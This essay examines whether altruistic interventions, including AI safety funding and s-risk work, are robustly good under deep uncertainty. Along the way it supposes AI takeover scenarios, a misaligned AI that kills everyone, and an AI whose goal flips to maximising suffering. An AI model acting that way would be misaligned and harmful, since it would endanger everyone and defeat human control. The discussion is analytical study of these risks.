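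In the last case, the lobbyist only tries to persuade officials. This reduces the expected benefit but not necessarily the harm. Suppose a campaign has a 1 per cent chance of changing policy, and the change would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit is a reduction of 0.0001 percentage points. But the campaign takes up officials' time whether or not it succeeds, and if that raised the risk of extinction from AI by just 0.0001 percentage points, it would cancel the expected benefit.

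Tony gets off well before the first realistic station but can't say exactly where the border is. Buhler uses this to challenge DiGiovanni. If some imaginary choices are clear, someone has to show that *every* realistic choice lies beyond the border. Buhler doesn't use the story to look for a realistic choice that lies before it. A reader objected that the early stations are clear only because their descriptions specify the long-term result. A button labelled "guaranteed catastrophe" would be much less clear, since the label might be false. Buhler answered with the example of the superhuman AI, whose success is likely but not certain, and the reader agreed that this might work if people have some understanding of the long-term consequences.

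The story is more useful for finding doubts than for judging how serious they are. Each of Tony's mechanisms is plausible, but she gives no reason to think that a larger budget for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons would alarm rivals more than it would hinder states seeking those weapons. Historians could look for evidence on this in the records of past programmes, but those records can't show whether survivors of a nuclear war would be wiser.

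### Extreme suffering

On nearly every moral view, preventing suffering on an astronomical scale would be good, other things being equal. A donor who works on risks of such suffering (s-risks) therefore doesn't have to decide whether human survival is good. But the outcomes they want to prevent are very unlikely.

Suppose a project lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by one in a million, and the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a more ordinary disaster. The expected benefit is the same as making the ordinary disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. If the project also made that disaster 0.1 percentage points more likely, this side effect would cancel the benefit.

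The donor could reply that astronomical suffering is a million times as bad, not a thousand, so the ordinary disaster hardly matters. But the project might also make astronomical suffering more likely in some other way. The donor then has to compare a one-in-a-million decrease in its probability with an increase that might be half or twice as large, and raising the stakes doesn't help because it scales both sides equally. DiGiovanni argues that whether an intervention is good or bad overall shouldn't depend on such comparisons, because we probably can't tell a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001 by intuition.

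AI safety work could increase s-risks. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks ...*, notes that an AI with no interest in minds might kill everyone and leave nobody to suffer. Safety work that prevents this would preserve a civilisation in which astronomical suffering is possible.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by comparing AI development to throwing a dart at a board. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. Some areas around it are terrible, because an AI with a slightly distorted version of human goals might care about suffering in the wrong way. An AI with unrelated goals, such as making paperclips, misses the board and creates no suffering beyond perhaps its own. Byrnes thinks companies will hit the board even without safety researchers, since everyone wants an AI that does roughly what they ask. On this view, safety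 research improves the aim and moves the dart from the dangerous areas towards the bullseye.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of near misses lead to astronomical suffering and that no other throws do. Safety work then lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points if it shifts ten percentage points of probability from near misses to bullseyes, but raises it by the same amount if it shifts ten points from complete misses to near misses. Today's leading models learn from human writing and mostly do roughly what people ask, which gives some support to Byrnes's view of where the dart lands.

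MichaelStJules doubted that an AI would be safe even if it shared human values. Such an AI might help create vast numbers of new minds, some of which could suffer, and might come into conflict with other powerful agents. Teaching an AI what people value also teaches it what they most fear, which could be dangerous if its goals were reversed by accident.

Byrnes thought some research could only help, such as working out what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's memory and turns "minimise suffering" into "maximise suffering". He compared safety research to studying the rules of a new board game. A team that spends an hour with the rulebook may come up with some bad ideas, but he would still bet on it against a team that threw the rulebook away. The comparison is persuasive for research whose only effect is to make people better prepared, but weaker for published work, which others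 can use for their own purposes. Byrnes accepted that some publications carry this risk but thought most technical safety work did not, and MichaelStJules asked how anyone could tell.

### The change of leadership at the Center on Long-Term Risk

In January 2025, doubts of this sort led Jesse Clifton to announce that he was stepping down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation founded to reduce s-risks. For six years he had thought that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world. Over the previous year or so, however, arguments for cluelessness had increasingly convinced him that nobody knows whether interventions aimed at s-risks reduce or increase expected suffering.

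Clifton moved to part-time work at the Center and joined Polaris Ventures, a funder, part-time to lead its animal welfare grants. He gave some weight to ignoring consequences that he had no idea how to evaluate, which favours work with near-term effects. He also thought that moral considerations other than consequences might favour fighting the worst injustices happening now. But he wasn't confident that cluelessness left the case for animal welfare intact.

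The rest of the Center's conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view about s-risks, but the other staff and the board had not. The team's agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements, because its members developed the arguments together. It does show that people with a strong professional reason to believe in s-risk work could lose confidence in it, which is unusual.

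Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said they took the arguments seriously and agreed that s-risk work has problems with robustness, "particularly due to the low absolute likelihood of the outcomes we wish to prevent". But they remained convinced that the mission should continue, and planned to revise the strategy in light of the research on robustness and recent advances in AI.

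## What follows when an intervention fails a test

Clifton changed jobs because of doubts about robustness, while his successors accepted some of the same doubts and continued the work. So knowing that an intervention fails a test isn't enough to decide what to do.

DiGiovanni would suspend judgment, but only about total consequences. In a 2026 summary, DiGiovanni concludes that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

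Suppose someone wonders whether to kick a puppy. Nobody can add up all the consequences of the kick, so impartial altruism gives no verdict. DiGiovanni thinks a moral view that gives no verdict provides no reason against either choice. The person should then decide based on their other moral views, nearly all of which forbid the kick.

Suspending judgment is therefore different from doing nothing, since the AI safety donor has no impartial reason to keep the money either. If the donor has promised it to the researchers, the promise is a good reason to pay. But the donor can't claim to expect the grant to make the world better overall.

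DiGiovanni claims that the effects a donor leaves out by ignoring unawareness have an expected value with no clear sign, so a small known benefit isn't enough to decide whether to fund an intervention. If that expected value were zero, a donor could reasonably ignore unawareness and fund whatever then looked best.

### Best guesses, cancelling out and rules of thumb

The most common alternative is to choose one probability distribution and maximise expected value. Greaves and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares regard reluctance to commit to a number as a psychological difficulty rather than an argument against doing so. DiGiovanni answers that any single number would be arbitrary, because the evidence doesn't favour it over many others. Precise forecasts have a track record in fields such as geopolitics, but *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that this doesn't settle how precise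 our beliefs should be, especially about unfamiliar subjects.

Another argument for precision is that people who find options incomparable can lose out through a series of trades. Take the grant from the first example of imprecise probabilities, worth +7 on one distribution and −2 on the other. Suppose a donor holds an improved version worth +8 and −1:

1. The donor swaps the improved grant for doing nothing, since neither is better than the other.
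2. The donor then swaps doing nothing for the original grant, for the same reason.

The donor has lost one unit on both distributions, although each swap seemed acceptable. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. A donor who remembers holding the improved grant can refuse the second swap. This defence seems reasonable, though it means that two people with the same beliefs and options may have to choose differently because of their pasts.

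A donor could also keep precise values by assuming that unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni objects that new discoveries undermine this assumption. Once a campaigner for digital minds learns that the campaign might help a hostile AI, nothing guarantees that the reasons to expect more bad news exactly balance the reasons not to. This doesn't prove that the assumption was wrong before any such discoveries, but effective altruists have already made many, so they are no longer in that position.

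David Thorstad and Mogensen suggested in 2020 that clueless people could rely on heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. DiGiovanni replies in the 2026 summary that we still need a reason to think following such a rule leads to better total consequences.

Past success might be such a reason. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen modern technology but might have done well by promoting peace and wisdom. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. Human biology and economic forces largely determined how people's lives went over the next two centuries, whereas the far future may depend on very different things, such as how superhuman AIs settle space. The altruist's success also looks less certain once we include animals, because stable, prosperous societies went on to build factory farms.

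Another heuristic, trusting simple arguments, can mislead when an action has many unlikely effects, because together they can outweigh a certain one. The reason for the heuristic is that an argument with many steps has more places to go wrong. Suppose an action has one certain effect worth +1 and a hundred possible effects of the same size, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening. If we don't know whether the possible effects are good or bad, their combined expected value could be anything from −10 to +10. A supporter of the heuristic would have to show that most of the hundred cancel out.

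### Why beating inaction is not enough

Even an intervention that passes both tests may not be the one to choose. In the earlier example of a modest project and a risky one, only the modest project beat inaction, but it wasn't better than the risky one.

DiGiovanni uses this point to question the value of looking for robust projects. Suppose a donor would back the risky project in a later crisis if they do nothing now, but the modest one if they spend the intervening years studying robustness. Studying then replaces the risky project's values of +5 and −2 with the modest project's +1 and +1, so by the maximality rule it is not better than doing nothing. This is true even if the study has no side effects and the donor's values never change.

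A project can become doubtful if it has even a small chance of displacing someone else's doubtful project. Suppose a project worth +1 on every distribution has a 10 per cent chance of displacing another, whose value could be anything from −30 to +30. The displacement adds between −3 and +3, so the total lies between −2 and +4.

Ambitious projects often compete for the same staff and money, so this could affect many interventions that look robust in isolation.

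It is also unclear what counts as inaction. DiGiovanni suggests it might be the life a person would choose if impartial altruism gave no guidance. For one donor that might mean a longer holiday, and for another a monthly gift to a local hospital. An intervention could be better than the holiday but not comparable with the gift.

### The 2026 competition and mixed actions

The EA Forum held a week of debate on these questions from 17 to 23 August 2026, linked to a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The competition received 76 essays. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen judged them and gave the main prizes to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, to Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, and to a writer using the name Impartial Partially. They withheld an "outlier" prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds, but left it open for later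 submissions.

The withheld prize is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one judge wrote the argument and the other two had defended similar views. The judges' comments on particular essays are more useful.

Thornley argues that DiGiovanni's own assumptions justify some preferences. He imagines a person so clueless about a proposition X that its probability could be below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. The person can bet on X and save 100 lives if it is true, bet against X and save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. They can also flip a fair coin to choose between the two bets. The table gives the expected number of lives saved.

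| Option | X has probability 0.5% | X has probability 50% | X has probability 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X being true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Bet on X being false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one life for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet is always better than saving one life, so the maximality rule gives no reason to prefer either of them. But the coin flip is better on every distribution. Thornley shows that this generalises. If an action doesn't have the highest expected value on any distribution, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. (The result requires a finite number of basic actions, or something close to it, and a suitably complete set of distributions.)

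He concludes that people should avoid actions that are best on no distribution and may choose any action that is the sole best on at least one. They could pick a distribution from the set and maximise expected value on it. This would be almost the same as acting on an ordinary best guess, except that they would regard their choice as permissible rather than best.

Thornley proposed finding actions to avoid by comparing each action with slightly different ones. He doubted that reflection could ever show that a $5 gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is better than both a $4.99 gift and a $5.01 gift. But a commenter pointed out that the three gifts might be equally good, in which case $5 could still be tied for best. Thornley agreed that his test doesn't rule actions out and that a harder test would have to replace it.

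Clifton's main objection is that being best on one distribution is only weak support. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. He would not let such weak support override other moral views. He also finds it odd to prefer a coin flip between bets when the person will have no reason to prefer the chosen bet to saving one life, however the coin lands.

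Thornley's example is still a good objection to the claim that no preference is ever justified. It helps the AI safety donor much less. Funding the research is best in three of DiGiovanni's six cases and not funding it is best in the other three, so both are permissible under Thornley's rule.

### Degrees of justification

Vinding objects to the maximality rule itself. Suppose some beings face torture for life, and an action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under the maximality rule, the action is no better than doing nothing. But if a tiny piece of evidence rules out the extra nanosecond, the rule makes the action better than doing nothing.

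*Should you go with your best guess?* attributes the rule's permissiveness to the enormous scope of impartial consequentialism. This defence is weaker in the torture case, which needn't involve the far future. One commenter replied instead that it means nothing to call one distribution in a set an outlier, because the set is not a committee in which the majority should win. Our reaction to the torture case might also come from other moral reasons.

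Vinding suggests that justification should come in degrees. For an action whose expected value compared with inaction runs from a negative number L to a positive number H, his simplest measure is

D = (L + H) / (H − L).

The score runs from −1 to +1. An action worth between −1 and +100 scores 99/101, or 0.98, whereas one worth between −10 and +10 scores zero. A small change in the range changes the score only slightly. The score isn't suitable for ranking actions, because any action sure to be beneficial scores 1, however small the benefit. To rank actions, Vinding compares the midpoints of their ranges.

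Clifton objects that comparing midpoints can make irrelevant facts decisive. In Vinding's example in reply, actions A and B have different expected values under four distributions. Z is a background fact that neither action affects, such as the welfare of a distant civilisation.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
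| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint without Z, but B has the higher midpoint with it. Vinding suggests that this may be acceptable, since we are comparing expectations about whole worlds. But a donor choosing between two charities shouldn't have to work out the welfare of a civilisation that neither charity can reach. Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the differences between the actions, which in this example is zero with or without Z. That method can lead to cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

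Mogensen wonders what a degree of preference means when a person must decide whether to choose A over B. Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that anyone knows the ends of the ranges well enough to compute a score. Vinding accepts that the scores will be vague but thinks some comparisons will be clear enough. His proposal is most convincing where one end of the range is much farther from zero than the other, as in the torture case.

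### Bracketing

Bracketing means basing a choice only on the effects we aren't clueless about. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé developed two versions in 2025. In *bottom-up bracketing*, we ask which option is better for each person, leave out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the effects on the rest. In *top-down bracketing*, we look for the largest groups for which the total effect is clear, and prefer an option if it is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none.

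The two can disagree. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) takes an example from Kollin and colleagues in which the result depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
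| Option B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off under A whether or not the event occurs. Person 2 has higher expected welfare under A only if the event's probability is above two thirds, and Person 3 only if that probability is below one third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves out Persons 2 and 3 and favors A. Top-down bracketing counts all three together and favors B, which gives a higher total in either case. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

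*Impartial Partially* defends A by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Person 1 could object to B, while Persons 2 and 3 have no settled objection to either option. An example with infinitely many people supports the idea that individuals matter separately. Suppose each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, has one person, and everyone then gains 100 units. Each level still has exactly one person, even though everyone is better off.

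That case shows that a list of welfare levels can leave out something important. It is less clear that the case justifies choosing a total of 11 over a guaranteed total of 20. Mogensen adds that the answer depends on how we identify people. If we use "Twiggy" to name whoever would get 20 under B, A is certain to be 20 units worse for Twiggy.

One of DiGiovanni's objections is that people could group effects to get whatever result they want. Impartial Partially answers this by treating each person as the unit, which fixes the grouping in advance. In Mogensen's charity example, Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours bednets over granting wishes.

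Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that bottom-up bracketing would settle many real choices, because our actions affect who will exist. Suppose Alice will exist only if we choose A, and her life will be happy. If not existing counts as zero welfare, A is better for her. B is better for other happy people who will exist only if we choose B. Counting all these people brings back the uncertainty that bracketing was meant to remove.

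We could leave Alice out by denying that anyone has a level of welfare in a world where they don't exist. But the view in Impartial Partially is that we should count her if her life would be terrible, even though some choices will then remain unsettled. Clifton has considered bracketing places and times instead of people, which would give more verdicts, but places don't seem to matter morally in themselves.

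For the AI safety donor, bracketing could remove doubts about distant side effects, but not the doubt about condition (i). If takeover would be bad for everyone alive today, whether each of them gains or loses depends on whether the research makes takeover less or more likely. Unless the donor knows which it does, bottom-up bracketing leaves them all out.

### A simulation of clueless agents

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, uses a simulation to argue that acting can reduce cluelessness. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

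The first experiment gave simulated agents ten interventions of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. Agents got noisy feedback whenever they tried an intervention. Each run had 500 steps, and there were 300 runs. Three of the strategies were:

- choosing with precise probabilities, which earned about 661 on average;
- using imprecise probabilities and picking at random among the options that no other option beat, which earned about 670;
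- using the same imprecise probabilities but acting only when the worst estimate for an intervention was above zero, which earned nothing.

The cautious agents never acted in any run. Their initial ranges included harm, so they stayed with the safe option and never got the feedback that could have narrowed those ranges. The agents that picked at random learned quickly and did as well as those with precise probabilities, since the difference between 661 and 670 was small enough to be due to chance.

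The second experiment removed the feedback and let agents choose only once. A precise best guess then did no better than a coin flip, which is consistent with DiGiovanni's argument.

In the third experiment, agents could stay in a familiar domain worth 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar domain was worth 2 per step if favourable. If harmful, it caused a single loss of 50, after which the agent could return. With T steps in total, entering is better if the chance of a favourable domain is above

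51 / (T + 51).

The threshold is 34 per cent for 100 steps, about 17 per cent for 250 and 9 per cent for 500. Suppose an agent could say only that the chance lay between 15 and 90 per cent. With 500 steps, the whole range would be above the threshold, so the agent would be justified in exploring even under the maximality rule. With 250 steps, the threshold would fall within the range, so the agent could not determine whether exploring was justified.

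DiGiovanni raises three objections. First, the argument for cluelessness doesn't imply that we should do nothing, so the cautious agents aren't following it. Second, learning something new is much easier than learning everything that determines whether an action does more good than harm. Third, nobody knows how many steps remain.

Whether to explore also depends on how much the agent could lose. If exploring a harmful domain destroyed everything, the agent would lose all T units it could have had by staying at home, while a favourable domain would gain it an extra T units. It should then explore only if the chance of success is above one half, however long the horizon. The simulation is therefore a good argument for trying small, reversible projects with measurable results, such as changes on a chicken farm, but gives much less support to projects that could cause a permanent AI takeover.

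### Robust decision making and regret

Planners faced deep uncertainty long before this debate. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *robust decision making* for problems such as managing water supplies in a changing climate. Instead of starting with a forecast, they start with a plan:

1. Run the plan through a computer model under thousands of different assumptions.
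2. Identify the combinations of assumptions under which it fails.
3. Change the plan to make those failures less likely or less serious.
4. Compare the revised plan with the alternatives, then repeat the process.

Planners often measure failure by *regret*, the difference between a plan's result and the best result any available plan would have achieved under the same assumptions. The *minimax regret* rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

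We can apply this rule to the figures from DiGiovanni's model of AI safety research. If the research's total effect would be −0.0122, funding it has a regret of 0.0122. If the effect would be +0.0058, not funding it has a regret of 0.0058. The table also gives Vinding's score, D, for funding the research.

| Assumptions | Worst regret from funding | Worst regret from not funding | Better by minimax regret | D |
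|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six cases | 0.0122 | 0.0058 | Not funding | −0.36 |
| Every quantity varies freely within its range | 0.0845 | 0.0920 | Funding | 0.04 |
| The same, but Malevolent's probability stays fixed | 0.0350 | 0.0365 | Funding | 0.02 |

When an intervention is compared with inaction and the range includes both harm and benefit, minimax regret and Vinding's score always give the same answer, because both depend on which end of the range is farther from zero. They give an answer where the maximality rule gives none, but here that answer depends on which cases we include.

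The verdicts in favour of funding are also fragile. If the lowest plausible change in the probability of "Other" were −0.026 instead of −0.021, the worst total with every quantity free to vary would be −0.0945, and not funding would be better. The same shift of half a percentage point reversed the midpoint calculation.

Some donors can give part of the money. If a smaller grant has proportionately smaller effects, a donor using minimax regret would give about 32 per cent of the full amount on the six cases and 52 per cent when every quantity varies freely. Giving 32 per cent reduces the worst regret on the six cases to about 0.0039, but even a partial grant is worse than no grant in the cases where research does harm.

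Changing the plan may be the most useful step in Lempert's method. In one pair of DiGiovanni's cases, the research does harm when most of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Other. If the donor could add a project that directs all of this probability to Benevolent instead, for example by preventing a war, the total in that case would rise from −0.0003 to +0.0010.

In the worst case, where human control is worth much less than AI control, the same change would only raise the total from −0.0122 to −0.0104, so the research would still do harm. Because a better plan can fix a side effect but can't make a bad target good, robust decision making is better suited to failures of implementation robustness than to failures of outcome robustness.

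### Strategies that are meant to be robust

Some donors look for strategies that are less exposed to unknown considerations. Vinding recommends research into which interventions help. He argues that unawareness is a reason to do such research, because part of its purpose is to discover what we have missed. But the research's outcome robustness depends on what people do with the results. In Bostrom's series of arguments about nanotechnology, each new argument reversed the previous conclusion, so a donor who learned only one more argument might have moved from a correct conclusion to a wrong one.

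Research can also have side effects, although keeping sensitive findings private reduces them. Suppose a study has a 1 per cent chance of finding a project worth +100 on every distribution, and is otherwise useless. Its expected value is +1 before side effects. If the side effects are worth between −0.5 and +0.5, the study is still better than nothing, but if they range from −2 to +2, the maximality rule favours neither the study nor doing nothing. The strongest candidates are therefore cheap studies of questions whose answers would change a decision soon, such as how well electrical stunning works on shrimp.

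Saving money does very well on condition (i), because money that a donor doesn't spend is usually still there later. Its outcome robustness is more doubtful, because the money is useful only if the donor eventually spends it well, and the donor's values may change before then. Vinding cites long-term studies that find people's core values fairly stable in adulthood, which gives some reassurance about saving over a few decades.

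Saving can also do harm while the donor waits. Children who would have slept under bednets may die, and other donors might copy the example and neglect an urgent project. DiGiovanni thinks such side effects could easily outweigh the benefit of saving when nobody can estimate either well. Vinding replies that large side effects don't make the arguments on both sides equally strong. That is fair, but a stronger argument on one side isn't enough for a donor who uses the maximality rule.

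Building a movement is another way to increase what future altruists can do. It is riskier than saving because it changes many other people's behaviour. Early publicity about AI risk brought in safety researchers but may also have encouraged people to found AI companies. "Influence for people with good values" is also a broad target, covering access to advanced AI, sway over governments and bargaining power, and increasing one of these might reduce another. In DiGiovanni's example, helping the United States win a race to build AI might give liberal democratic values more influence but also raise the risk that the AI is misaligned.

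DiGiovanni considers preventing a bad *lock-in*, a near-term event that fixes the course of the future, one of the strongest approaches in theory. The event is close enough to influence, and its effects would last. But even a correct ranking of the possible futures isn't enough. Suppose that Benevolent is better than Rogue, that Rogue is better than Malevolent, and that an intervention moves ten percentage points from Rogue to Benevolent and one point from Rogue to Malevolent. With Rogue worth 0.5 and Malevolent worth −0.5:

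- If Benevolent is worth 1, the total is 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 1 = +0.04.
- If Benevolent is worth 0.55, the total is 0.10 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.005.

The intervention reduces the risk of takeover in both cases. But it does harm in the second, because a small chance of a much worse future outweighs a large chance of a slightly better one.

Michael St. Jules has proposed combining interventions that hedge against each other's failures. Suppose one project is worth +5 on the first distribution and −2 on the second, while another is worth −2 and +5. Each is worse than doing nothing on one distribution. If a donor divides the money equally and half the money has half the effect, the portfolio is worth +1.5 on both distributions.

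Giving to both projects uses the same arithmetic as Thornley's coin flip. It also avoids Clifton's worry about what happens once the coin has landed, because the donor can make both gifts at once. Each project can fail one of the tests on its own, as long as the other project does enough good in the cases where the first one fails.

Projects whose errors really are opposite are hard to find. If both projects are worth −2 on a third distribution, the portfolio is too. A donor can hedge against a known harm, such as shoppers switching from chicken to shrimp, but hedging against something nobody has thought of is much harder. Hedging can also fail if the harm becomes irreversible before the other project has time to work.

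Even when the hedge succeeds, the portfolio is better than doing nothing but not comparable with either project alone. A donor needs a further reason to choose it over either one, such as wanting to avoid doing harm on any probability distribution they take seriously.
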